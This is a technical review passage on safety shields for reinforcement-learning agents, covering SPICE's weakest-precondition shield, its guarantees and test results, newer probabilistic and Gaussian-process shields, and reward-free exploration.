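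Unions of polyhedra can describe almost any region to the desired precision. For example, engineers can enclose a round pillar in a square, but the area marked unsafe is then 27% larger than the pillar. An octagon reduces the excess to about 5% but divides the safe region into eight overlapping pieces instead of four.

When the shield plans ahead, the robot may be in a different piece at each step. With four pieces and a horizon of five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of pieces, and with eight pieces there are 32,768. An exact calculation may have to consider every sequence, so its running time grows exponentially with the horizon and becomes far too long for a check that runs before every action.

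Anderson and colleagues avoid this by swapping the order of "and" and "or". The exact requirement lets the robot be in a different safe piece at each step, whereas SPICE requires it to stay in the same one throughout. With four pieces, the shield has only four cases to consider, however long the horizon is. It solves one quadratic program for each piece and uses the solution whose first action is closest to the proposed one.

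The new requirement is stricter, so any plan that satisfies it also satisfies the exact one. But it rules out safe plans that cross from one piece to another within the horizon. Anderson and colleagues use the example of a robot on a flat surface whose upper-left part is unsafe. If p is the robot's horizontal position and q its vertical position, the safe region consists of the piece p ≥ 2 and the piece q ≤ 1. For a horizon of two, the exact requirement is

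(p₁ ≥ 2 or q₁ ≤ 1) and (p₂ ≥ 2 or q₂ ≤ 1),

and after the swap it becomes

(p₁ ≥ 2 and p₂ ≥ 2) or (q₁ ≤ 1 and q₂ ≤ 1).

Suppose the robot is at p = 1.75 and q = 0.75, moving right at speed 2 and up at speed 1.5, and its policy proposes no acceleration. In each step it moves by 0.1 times its speed, so it will be at (1.95, 0.90) after one step and (2.15, 1.05) after two. The first position is safe because q is below 1 and the second because p is above 2, so the plan meets the exact requirement.

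It fails the stricter one. The robot cannot be in the piece p ≥ 2 for both steps, because p will be 1.95 after the first step whatever the robot does. To stay in the piece q ≤ 1, it has to lower its vertical position after the second step from 1.05 to 1. An acceleration a changes that position by 0.01a, so the shield replaces the proposed vertical acceleration of 0 with −5. If the robot's motors cannot produce that acceleration, the shield finds no plan, even though doing nothing would have been safe.

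The shield stops restricting the vertical motion one step later. The robot is then at p = 1.95 and still moving right at 2, so its next two positions will be 2.15 and 2.35, both in the piece p ≥ 2. It has lost a little height and can carry on.

It can change pieces because the two overlap in the lower-right corner, where p is at least 2 and q is at most 1. A robot in the overlap is in both pieces at once, so it can follow a plan that stays in the first piece until it gets there and then switch to plans that stay in the second. Anderson and colleagues argue that useful safe regions nearly always have such overlaps or can be given them, and they consider three ways in which two pieces might fail to overlap:

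- If the pieces do not touch, no safe path leads directly from one to the other, so the shield rules out nothing that the robot could have done.
- If they share a side, as two adjoining rooms might share a wide doorway, engineers can add a third piece that covers the doorway and reaches into both rooms. This adds no new states to the safe region, but gives the robot an overlap on each side.
- If they meet only at something thinner, such as a single point on a flat surface, any path between them passes arbitrarily close to unsafe states. The slightest disturbance could push the robot into one, so no method could guarantee a safe crossing.

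By this argument, the robot can get from one piece to another, but not necessarily at full speed. At each step before the switch, the shield needs a plan that keeps the robot in the first piece for the whole horizon. If the overlap is narrow, the robot may have to approach slowly enough to stop or turn within it.

Uncertainty about the next state is another reason for wide overlaps. After the swap, SPICE computes a weakest precondition for each piece and joins the results with "or". Anderson and colleagues write this as an exact equality, but Dijkstra showed that splitting "or" this way loses nothing only when each input has a single possible outcome. SPICE's linear model allows a range of outcomes.

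For example, suppose that positions up to 5 form one safe piece and positions from 4.9 upwards form another, so that every position is safe. The model predicts that a robot will be at 4.95, with an error of at most 0.1. The robot could end up anywhere from 4.85 to 5.05, and neither piece contains that whole range, so the shield would reject the action even though it is safe. If the second piece began at 4.8, the overlap would be 0.2 wide, twice the largest error, and one of the pieces would contain the full range for any predicted position. This kind of mistake only leads the shield to reject safe actions, so it may reduce the agent's reward but cannot make an approved plan less safe.

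## What does the shield guarantee, and how much safer was it in tests?

SPICE allows an action only if at least one plan that begins with it is safe according to SPICE's model. Anderson and colleagues proved that this keeps the agent safe with a probability that depends on how often the model is wrong. They also trained agents on ten simulated control tasks and counted violations, meaning entries into unsafe states.

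### The safety theorem

The theorem rests on two numbers that describe the learned model. The error bound ε is the largest prediction error that the shield allows for. The probability that the true next state is further than ε from the prediction is at most δ_M, whatever the state and action. If the shield checks every action, then after i steps, for any i up to the safety horizon, the agent is in a safe state with probability at least

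(1 − δ_M)ⁱ.

The guarantee holds because the shield chooses actions that are safe for every prediction error up to ε, so the agent stays safe as long as all predictions are at least that accurate. Each prediction is accurate enough with probability at least 1 − δ_M, and i predictions in a row are all accurate enough with probability at least (1 − δ_M)ⁱ. The agent may well be safer than this, because a bad prediction often does no harm. For example, if a car drives at 0.5 and the limit is 1, an error of 0.1 in its predicted speed doesn't put it over the limit.

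The theorem assumes that δ_M holds for all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried. This is hard to believe early in training, when the model has been trained on only a few episodes. Even a model that predicts well where it has data can predict badly in the unfamiliar states that the agent reaches by exploring.

The theorem also assumes that the linear model the shield builds around the current state has an error range that contains the learned model's prediction at every state the agent could reach within the horizon. For example, if the car with air resistance from the previous section can accelerate or brake by at most 1, it can go from speed 0.9 to speeds between about 0.3 and 1.3 in five steps. At speed 0.3, the straight line that replaces the air-resistance curve is off by about 0.007, so ε would have to grow from 0.01 to about 0.017 to satisfy the assumption.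 In practice, SPICE calculates an error range that is valid with high probability near the current state, which is weaker than the theorem requires.

The last assumption is that a safe plan always exists. The theorem in the paper's main text requires only that the agent start in a safe state, but the proof in the appendix also assumes *realizable safety*, which means that some sequence of actions leads only through states where the shield can find a plan. Even this seems slightly too weak, because the shield may instead approve an action that leaves no safe plan at the next step, as with the car without brakes. The proof works if a plan exists at every state the agent reaches. Ambadkar and colleagues note that SPICE and similar methods all rely on such an assumption, and that it is hard to guarantee when the model is learned.

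Anderson and colleagues conclude that SPICE can violate a constraint only if its model is wrong, whereas other statistical methods may also choose actions that are unsafe according to their own models. This is an advantage, but the conclusion depends on the last assumption, because a car that is already too close to a wall to stop will crash even if the shield's model is perfect.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

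Suppose engineers want the agent to be safe with probability 0.95 after five steps. They need (1 − δ_M)⁵ ≥ 0.95, which gives

δ_M ≤ 1 − 0.95^(1/5) ≈ 0.0102.

The model may therefore miss by more than ε in about one prediction out of a hundred.

Anderson and colleagues print a different formula for this conversion. With δ as the permitted probability of harm and k as the horizon, it is

δ_M < 1 − (1 − δ)/exp(k − 1).

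For δ = 0.05 and k = 5, this gives about 0.98, so the model could be wrong 98% of the time. With that value, the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of less than two in a billion. The formula also allows a worse model as the horizon grows, when a longer horizon should require a better one. The formula, which also appears in Anderson's dissertation, is probably a slip for 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/(k−1)), which gives 0.013 here. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem or the experiments, but anyone who used the formula to decide when a model was good enough would get a useless shield.

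Most episodes last much longer than five steps. If a safe plan exists at every step, the same argument extends to longer runs, but the guarantee weakens. With δ_M = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of completing 100 steps safely is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 95% would require a δ_M of about 0.0005.

Engineers can lower δ_M without improving the model by choosing a larger ε, but this makes the shield more cautious. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution, an ε of 2.6 standard deviations would give a δ_M of about 0.01, and 3.5 standard deviations would give about 0.0005.

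### When does training reach the best safe policy?

An agent that never moves may be perfectly safe, so a safety guarantee alone is not enough. Anderson and colleagues' second theorem concerns *regret*, which here means how much less reward the shielded policies earn than the best safe policy, averaged over T rounds of training. Up to a constant factor, the expected regret is at most

σ√(1/T + a) + β + L·p + m + d.

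The proof treats each round as a small change to the policy that increases reward, followed by a move to the nearest safe policy. The agent estimates from sampled episodes which change would increase reward. The letters, some of which differ from those in the paper, stand for the following:

- σ is the random variation in these estimates, and β is their systematic error.
- a is the error from correcting one action at a time, as the shield does, instead of finding the nearest safe policy.
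- p is the probability that the shield changes a proposed action, and L is how strongly the reward responds to a change in the policy.
- m is the difference between the learned model and the real environment.
- d is the difference between the policy that gathered the data and the one in training. If the first brakes 30% of the time in some state and the second 50%, the difference there is 0.2.

More training rounds reduce only the 1/T term. Suppose σ is 1, a is 0 and the other terms add up to 0.2. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound is 0.3 after 100 rounds and 0.21 after 10,000, and it never falls below 0.2. The paper's abstract describes SPICE as converging to the optimal safe policy under reasonable assumptions. For the theorem to prove this, a, β, p, m and d must all shrink to zero.

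The model error m may not shrink to zero, however much data the agent collects, because SPICE fits a piecewise linear model, which can only approximate curved dynamics. Even a small m can matter a great deal, since one step of the proof multiplies it by up to 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward per step, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this is 19,800 times that reward, while the total discounted reward can be at most 100 times it. An m of 0.001 could therefore account for about a fifth of the maximum total reward.

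The intervention term L·p disappears only if the agent stops proposing actions that the shield has to change. A car rewarded for distance has no reason to stop proposing them unless the reward also discourages speeding. It may keep proposing full acceleration at the speed limit, and the shield will keep reducing it. Then p is close to 1 and the bound is weak, even though the car drives about as fast as it safely can. A shielded policy can therefore be good when p is large, but the theorem can't be used to show it.

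### Violations on ten control tasks

Anderson and colleagues used the ten tasks from the earlier tests of REVEL. In the cruise-control task, a car follows another as closely as possible without crashing. In one of the obstacle tasks, a robot has to reach a target without entering a forbidden box in the middle. Two tasks are versions of standard control problems, the pendulum and the mountain car, and the others represent situations from robotics. The researchers trained each method on each task with nine random seeds, for at most 48 hours per run.

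They compared SPICE with CPO, which limits expected cost at each update, and with the conservative safety critic, which learns to predict failures. The critic's original code was unavailable, so they put a critic of the same design into SPICE's training loop in place of the shield. These two systems therefore differ mainly in how they check actions, though the comparison does not test the original critic software. CPO also learns its policy differently and does not practise inside a model, so differences between its results and SPICE's are harder to attribute to the shield. They left out a fourth method, which completed only 162 episodes on average in two days.

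The table shows the violations that Anderson and colleagues counted during training. The last column is the critic's count divided by SPICE's, so a number above 1 means SPICE had fewer violations.

| Task | CPO | Safety critic | SPICE | Critic ÷ SPICE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 | 0.48 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 | 0.90 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 | 398 |
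| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Noisy road 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 | 1.19 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 | 62 |
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 | 0.95 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 | 2.16 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Road 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 | 1.56 |

SPICE had fewer violations than CPO on all eight tasks where any occurred. Anderson and colleagues report that it reduced violations by an average of 89% compared with CPO and 73% compared with the critic. To calculate these averages, they divided the other method's violations by SPICE's on each of the eight tasks and took the geometric mean of the ratios, which was 9.48 for CPO and 3.77 for the critic. A ratio of 3.77 means that SPICE had about 27% as many violations, a 73% reduction.

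Two tasks account for nearly all of SPICE's advantage over the critic. Without the mountain car and the first obstacle task, the geometric mean ratio of the critic's violations to SPICE's falls from 3.77 to about 1.09, which means SPICE had only 8% fewer violations. The same change lowers the ratio for CPO from 9.48 to 2.78, which still means 64% fewer. Across all ten tasks, violations totaled 13,727 for CPO, 8,181 for the critic and 4,607 for SPICE, so SPICE had 66% fewer than CPO and 44% fewer than the critic.

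Compared with the critic, SPICE nearly eliminated violations on two tasks, reduced them by between 16% and 54% on three and increased them on three. The table does not show the steady improvement that readers might infer from the 73% average, and an engineer could not tell from these results which group a new task would fall into. The two largest reductions should not be dismissed as flukes, because a shield is meant to produce results like the drop from 2,389 violations to 6. SPICE's advantage over CPO is much more consistent.

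Anderson later reran four of the tasks for his dissertation. Both methods had far fewer violations. On the pendulum, SPICE had 64 instead of 1,211, and the critic had 136 instead of 2,610. The comparison between them barely changed. SPICE again had fewer violations than the critic on the pendulum and both two-dimensional road tasks, and more on cruise control, by 18 to 14. The geometric mean for these four tasks was 1.22, compared with 1.18 in the original results. Anderson did not rerun the mountain car or the first obstacle task, where SPICE had its two largest successes.

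### Where the critic did better

The critic had fewer violations than SPICE on cruise control, car racing and the second obstacle task. SPICE had more than twice as many on cruise control, but the difference was small on the other two.

Anderson and colleagues suggest two reasons. The shield's linear model can be a poor approximation, so the shield may approve a plan that is unsafe in the real environment. The shield also looks only five steps ahead, while the critic estimates whether an action will ever lead to failure, so it may detect a danger twenty steps away. They did not test either explanation separately. They consider the trade-off acceptable in many situations because SPICE had far fewer violations on average.

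In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu also argue that SPICE still has notable safety violations because it cannot extend its short horizon to cover a whole task. A longer horizon would help if the short one were the only problem.

### Why short and long horizons both fail

Anderson and colleagues repeated the experiment with several horizons. A horizon of one gave poor safety on most tasks because the agent easily got into states where no safe action remained. On the first obstacle task, violations fell steadily as the horizon grew.

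Very long horizons, however, led to more violations on cruise control, the mountain car and the noisy two-dimensional road. The margin the shield requires between the agent and the unsafe states grows with the horizon, and eventually no plan can maintain it, even when the agent could easily stay safe.

This can happen, for example, when a car has both a minimum and a maximum speed. Suppose its speed must stay between 0.95 and 1.00, and each step adds a disturbance of at most 0.01 in either direction. The car can stay within these limits by adjusting its speed back to 0.975 at each step, since the next disturbance then leaves it between 0.965 and 0.985. But the shield looks for a list of accelerations fixed in advance, which cannot respond to disturbances. The range of possible speeds therefore grows by 0.02 per step and reaches 0.06 after three steps, which is wider than the 0.05 allowed.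 A shield with a horizon of three or more would find no plan.

SPICE then has to rely on its simple backup controller more often, which is why violations rise with very long horizons.

A horizon of five worked well on most tasks, and Anderson and colleagues used it for all ten to keep the comparison simple. They expect that choosing a horizon for each task would give better results. Testing horizons in a simulator takes only computing time, but on a real robot a bad horizon could cause damage, so engineers would need another way to choose. Ambadkar and colleagues found the same trade-off in their shield.

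### The unprotected first round

The safety theorem does not cover SPICE's first round, when there is no shield yet. The version with the critic follows the same loop and also starts without a shield, so the first round is unlikely to explain the differences between the two.

The unprotected period at the start can still cause a large share of the harm. Anderson's dissertation includes a later shield, MSSC, that uses neural networks and also left the agent unprotected for the first few episodes in the tests. Of its 68 violations on the four tasks, 64 occurred before it had built its first model. A good shield that starts in the second round may come too late for a robot that a single fall could destroy. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues point out in *Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics* that a guarantee could cover the first policy if engineers supplied an approximate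 model, some initial data or a safe policy.

### Harder environments

SPICE's model was adequate for small control problems, but it failed when Anderson tried SPICE on a task with many more state variables, from the Safety Gym collection. The model could not represent the environment accurately, and the shield found no safe action from any starting state.

Ambadkar, Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE with a simple linear model on five other tasks. On all four that involved simulated running and walking robots, either training stopped or the agent never completed a safe episode. The largest of these tasks has a state of 348 numbers. On the fifth task, a pendulum, SPICE averaged 495 violations, while three methods that treat safety as a limit on penalties for unsafe behavior averaged between 91 and 184.

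This reverses the earlier result against CPO, although the three methods are newer and the test set-up was different. SPICE's learned model seems largely responsible. When Ambadkar and colleagues gave SPICE a more expressive one, its violations on the pendulum fell to 87. It could also train on two of the four robots, with 459 and 169 violations, but still failed on the other two.

### What did the extra safety cost?

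Anderson and colleagues also compared the rewards the agents earned during training. On most tasks, SPICE earned nearly as much as CPO and about as much as the critic. They call the loss of reward relatively modest and consider it acceptable where safety is critical.

The final rewards in Anderson's second test look less favourable:

| Task | CPO | Safety critic | SPICE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cruise control | 536 | 470 | 445 |
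| Noisy road 2D | −55 | −330 | −326 |
| Pendulum | −0.005 | −0.321 | −0.371 |
| Road 2D | −50 | −521 | −527 |

Higher numbers are better. CPO earned the most reward of the three on every task, by a wide margin on the two road tasks. The agents with the critic earned almost the same as those with SPICE, so the weakest-precondition shield may not be the cause of the lower reward. The cause could be something the two have in common, such as training inside a learned model.

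SPICE did learn quickly on one task, in which a robot had to reach a target area without crossing a forbidden one, and it needed less data than the critic to find a good policy. After 300 episodes of training, Anderson and colleagues sampled 100 runs from each method and plotted the worst. SPICE's worst run was safe, but CPO's and the critic's were not.

None of these comparisons measures the sample cost of safety, because every method in them was trying to be safe. To measure it, researchers would have to train the same model-based agent with and without the shield and count how many real episodes each version needed to reach the same reward. Anderson and colleagues did not run that experiment. When they call SPICE sample-efficient, they mean that learning a one-step model takes less data than training a neural network to predict danger. Their regret bound doesn't give the sample cost either,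 because it is stated in rounds of training and assumes a given model accuracy, with no estimate of how many episodes the agent needs to reach that accuracy.

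## How do newer shields learn their models, and do they slow learning?

SPICE's safety theorem assumes that its learned model is about equally reliable everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. Most of the newer shields, from 2025 and 2026, are more cautious about actions for which they have little data, and this caution may slow learning. Some of the newer studies train the same learner with and without a shield, which the tests of SPICE did not do.

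### Intervals that narrow with data

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues assume that engineers know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. For a robot on ice, they know that a step forward can end in a slip to the left, but not how often this happens. As the agent trains, the method counts how often each state follows each action and uses the counts to calculate an interval for each probability.

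The shield then uses the worst-case probabilities within these intervals. It permits an action if the agent could still stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action passes, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. An optimistic version uses the best-case probabilities instead. For example, if the permitted risk were 20% and an action's estimated risk were between 10% and 30%, the cautious shield would block the action and the optimistic one would permit it.

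This fallback is important early in training. Brorholt and colleagues update the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes, so the first shield is built without any data. It classifies almost every action as unsafe, and where it rates all actions as equally unsafe, the fallback permits all of them. The agent also takes a random action on 5% of its steps, whether or not the shield would permit it, so a 20-step episode has a 64% chance of including at least one such step.

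The method therefore has no proven limit on harm during training. Even without the random steps, the shield does not count the risk the agent has already taken, so a 5% limit at each state can allow a total risk above 5% per episode. The intervals in the main version also have no statistical guarantee. A version with guaranteed intervals needed more data, and its estimates sometimes stayed too imprecise.

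### Collecting the data before training

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) obtain a guarantee by gathering data in a simulator before the agent starts to learn. They sample every action in every state and calculate intervals that, with 95% confidence, contain all the true transition probabilities. Each episode begins with a budget for the probability of a violation, for example 5%. The shield permits only choices whose worst-case risk fits within the remaining budget. With 95% confidence, every policy that follows the shield keeps the probability of a violation within the initial budget, during and after training.

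This can take a lot of data. Suppose an environment has 1,000 possible transitions, and an action that could cause an accident has not done so in 100 tries. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 intervals at once, the method must allow for an accident probability of up to 10% for this action. After 1,000 tries without an accident, the figure falls to about 1.05%. Five such actions in a row could still have a combined risk of 5.2%, over a 5% limit.

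Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state, on two versions of each of three tasks. With too few samples, they sometimes could not build a shield that met the safety limit. With more, the agent's reward approached what it earned under a shield built from the true probabilities. They also built shields from a single estimate of each probability instead of an interval. Agents using these shields often earned high rewards but frequently failed to meet the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

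In an environment with 400 states and four actions, collecting 20,000 samples of each state-action pair would take 32 million transitions before the agent began to learn its task. That may be practical in a simulator. Brorholt and colleagues object that this approach does nothing to keep the agent safe while it collects the data, which makes it hard to use in the real world.

### A backup controller and a model that knows its margin of error

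Both of these methods build their shields on a finite list of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield for continuous states and actions. It models the dynamics with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give each prediction a margin of error that widens with distance from the data.

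As with REVEL, engineers supply a backup controller and a set of safe states that the system never leaves while that controller is running. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup controller then took over. The prediction for each future step is a range of likely states. If every range lies within the safe region and the last lies within the backup controller's set, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

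The shield permits a small risk at each step, and the guarantee is based on the sum of these risks. With a risk of 0.0001 per step, the probability that the agent stays safe is at least 98% over 200 steps and at least 90% over 1,000 steps. Checking such a small risk by simulation would take about 46,000 runs for every action, so the shield calculates the ranges with formulas instead.

These formulas assume that the model's margins of error are correct and that its predictions follow a normal distribution. Goodall and Belardinelli found that the predictions were roughly normal on most tasks, but on the obstacle tasks they failed a test for symmetry in most of the later steps. The margins of error are wrong early in training, when the model has little data, and the agent violated the constraints during this period.

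They compared the shielded agent with CPO and with PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty for unsafe behaviour as it learns. The table shows the average reward at the end of training on five of the ten tasks, with the probability of staying safe in brackets.

| Task | Shielded agent | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cartpole | 200.0 (100%) | 200.0 (100%) | 188.0 (91.0%) |
| Cartpole 2 | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
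| Mountain car | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The shielded agent was safe in every test on all ten tasks, but its performance relative to CPO varied a great deal. On the second cartpole task, where the agent balances a pole while pursuing another goal, it earned about a fifth of CPO's reward. On the mountain car task, it was both safer and more successful than CPO.

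The seemingly excellent result for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, involves no useful learning. The backup controller's safe set was so small that the shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the learned policy never acted. The robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward, and it earned its 1,000 points because the backup controller kept it upright.

### Giving each episode a budget of risk

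*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. The critic estimates the lowest expected future cost that the agent can achieve after each action. Every episode starts with a budget equal to the cost limit, or slightly less as a precaution. The agent proposes a probability and a share of the budget for each action.

The shield intervenes when the agent's proposal would exceed the budget on average. It then mixes in the action with the lowest cost estimate from the critic, with just enough probability to bring the average back within the budget. Suppose the remaining budget is 0.05, the agent proposes an action with an expected cost of 0.10, and the safest action has an expected cost of 0. Ignoring discounting, the shield gives each action a probability of one half. If the agent takes the risky action, it continues with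 a budget of 0.10, and otherwise with a budget of 0. A shield that checked each action separately against the limit would always block the risky one, so it could not use this mixture.

The critic gives a single number for each action and no margin of error, so the guarantee depends on how wrong it can be. If Δ is its largest error for any state and action, the expected cost of every policy during training is at most

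budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a critic error of 0.05 allows the cost to exceed its limit by 10. The limit was 10 on four of the six test tasks, so the bound would permit twice the limit on those tasks. An untrained critic's error could easily be larger than 0.05.

The agent did much better in practice. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli compared ProSh with five other methods on simulated robots, using three random seeds for each task. ProSh's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on two tasks with a speed limit, and after a few steps on two tasks where a robot circles inside a boundary. On the last two tasks, where a robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards, ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. CPO's average cost exceeded the limit on all six tasks.

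ProSh earned less reward than CPO on both goal tasks. PPO-Saute was the only reliably safe method on those tasks, but it earned hardly any reward. On Hopper, PPO-Saute was safe and earned the most reward of any method.

### What counts of violations leave out

To measure safety, Brorholt and colleagues count unsafe episodes, Goodall and Belardinelli report the probability of staying safe after training, and the tests of ProSh track average cost. None of these measures distinguishes a robot that briefly enters a forbidden zone ten times from one that stays in it for ten steps.

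Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker proposed a measure of safety during training in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. They take the highest value in each batch of training episodes and average these values over a stage of training, concentrating on the worst batches.

In one test, an agent had to get as close as possible to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden area. CPO and WCSAC both violated this constraint in 11% of training steps, but in the last third of training CPO scored 0.20 on the new measure and WCSAC scored 0.50. Episodes lasted up to 50 steps, so the longest violations were about 10 steps for CPO and 25 for WCSAC. If harm builds up over time, as when a motor overheats, the WCSAC agent is far more dangerous.

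A low score can also mislead. On three versions of this task, the method with the lowest scores late in training had learned to ignore the constraint. It drove through the forbidden area by the shortest route, which kept each violation short, but its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5.

An agent can also look safe because it fails early. If it falls over after a few steps, it may accumulate less total cost than an agent that stays upright and occasionally breaks the speed limit. Eckel and colleagues found this on Hopper, where the method with the lower total cost early in training also had much shorter episodes and a worse score on their measure.

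### How a shield can speed up learning

A shield can keep failures from ending an agent's episodes early. Suppose an episode can last 200 steps but ends at the first crash, and an untrained agent has a 5% chance of crashing at each step. Its average episode lasts about 20 steps. An agent whose shield prevents every crash gets about ten times as much experience from each episode. It also has less to learn, because it does not have to discover which actions cause crashes.

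In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compared agents trained with and without a shield on two small grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection. Both groups used the same kind of learning algorithm, and results were averaged over five runs of each. The shield was computed from an exact model, so the tests show how much a shield can help when its model doesn't have to be learned.

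In one world, the agent crosses slippery tiles near lava, where it has a 10% chance of slipping in the direction a tile slopes. Agents whose shields permitted a risk of 1% or 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell in throughout training.

The difference was greater in the other world, where an adversary patrols the grid and ends the task if it catches the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low. Pranger and Könighofer plotted learning curves but did not report how many episodes the agents needed to reach a set reward, so it is hard to say how much faster the shielded agents learned.

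A shield may also help an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and cannot explore. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen found that shields helped most when the dataset was small. With larger datasets, agents did equally well with and without a shield.

On cartpole, the agent with the Gaussian process shield learned more than ten times as fast as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but its speed may have little to do with shielding. The agent also practised inside its learned model, which those methods do not do, and it had a backup controller from the start. Goodall and Belardinelli did not train the same agent without a shield for comparison.

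### How a shield can slow it down

The clearest evidence that a shield can hinder an agent comes from the adaptive shields of Brorholt and colleagues. They ran each version 100 times on five tasks and compared it with an unshielded agent and with a shield given the true probabilities. In most tasks, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the shield given the true probabilities.

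However, it could reduce reward a lot. In one task, the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table shows the results after training.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---:|---:|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive shield | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The unshielded agent earned the most reward by taking risks that made disaster almost certain. The two shielded agents were about equally safe, but the one whose shield had to learn the probabilities earned less than half as much reward as the other.

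This is partly because the cautious shield blocks actions the agent has hardly tried as well as those known to be dangerous, so the agent never collects the data that would show which untried actions are harmless. In another task, an ant has to get around a predator without slipping towards it. Agents with the cautious shield found the goal but kept to a few narrow paths, while the unshielded agent and the one with the true probabilities explored more widely.

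This is why the agent takes some random actions that the shield has not approved. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted the random actions to approved ones, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had accepted one route. This made no difference on some tasks, where the first route was good enough, but on the ant and gravity tasks the agent missed better routes. The unapproved actions make training less safe, but without them the shield may never learn enough to allow more actions.

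Too much caution can even make the final policy less safe. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the shield kept the agent on one route simply because the agent had flown it often and its risks were known, even when an unexplored route might have been safer. An optimistic shield gave the agent more freedom to look for safer routes.

Updating the shield can also disrupt learning. After the first update, at 1,000 episodes, rewards fell on three of the five tasks because the new shield permitted very different actions and the agent had to adapt its policy. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the final reward from 5.27 to −10.74 on the ant task, but raised it from 57 to 79 on a task with several goals and scattered sinkholes. A likely explanation is that an early shield, built from little data, commits the agent to the first route that looks safe, whether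 or not it is a good one.

How far the shield looks ahead also affects safety and reward. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. Shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. On the gravity task, increasing the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5% and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

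The adaptive shield assumes that the agent can respond to what happens at each step, so a long lookahead does not cause the trouble it caused for SPICE.

Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter as data comes in. They also suggest replacing the purely random steps with ones that favour states and actions the agent has rarely tried, so that it learns more from each risk it takes.

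## How does an agent explore before it has a reward?

An agent that steers towards states and actions it has rarely tried, as Brorholt and colleagues suggest for adaptive shields, does not need a reward to decide where to go. In *reward-free exploration*, the agent collects all of its data in this way. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs episodes and records its states and actions, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, someone supplies a reward function, and the agent computes a policy for it from the recorded data, without further contact with the environment.

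With probability at least 1 − δ, the data are good enough to find a policy within ε of the best one for every possible reward function, even one an adversary designs after seeing the data. Jin and colleagues put no limit on safety violations, so the agent may crash as often as its exploration requires.

### When it pays to explore without a reward

Engineers often adjust a reward by trial and error. To find a workable penalty for the four-legged robot in CPO's tests, for example, they would normally have to retrain the robot for each penalty they try. With reward-free data, each attempt takes only computing time.

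Ridel and Cohen (2026) note in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that the reward can be unknown during data collection, for example in scientific experiments and personalised medicine. Reward-free exploration also suits an agent that has many tasks in one environment. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the first stage of a method for such agents.

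According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward-free exploration takes fewer samples than learning for each reward separately once there are roughly as many rewards as states. This assumes that the agent discards its old data whenever the reward changes, which isn't necessary.

### Going where the model is least certain

For each state and each step of the episode, Jin and colleagues' method assigns an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and runs a learning algorithm to maximize it. The agent then follows policies picked at random from those produced during training and uses the data to estimate the transition probabilities. The method can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach. If the total reward is at most 1 and no policy reaches a state more than once in a million episodes, misjudging what happens there changes the expected reward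 by at most a millionth.

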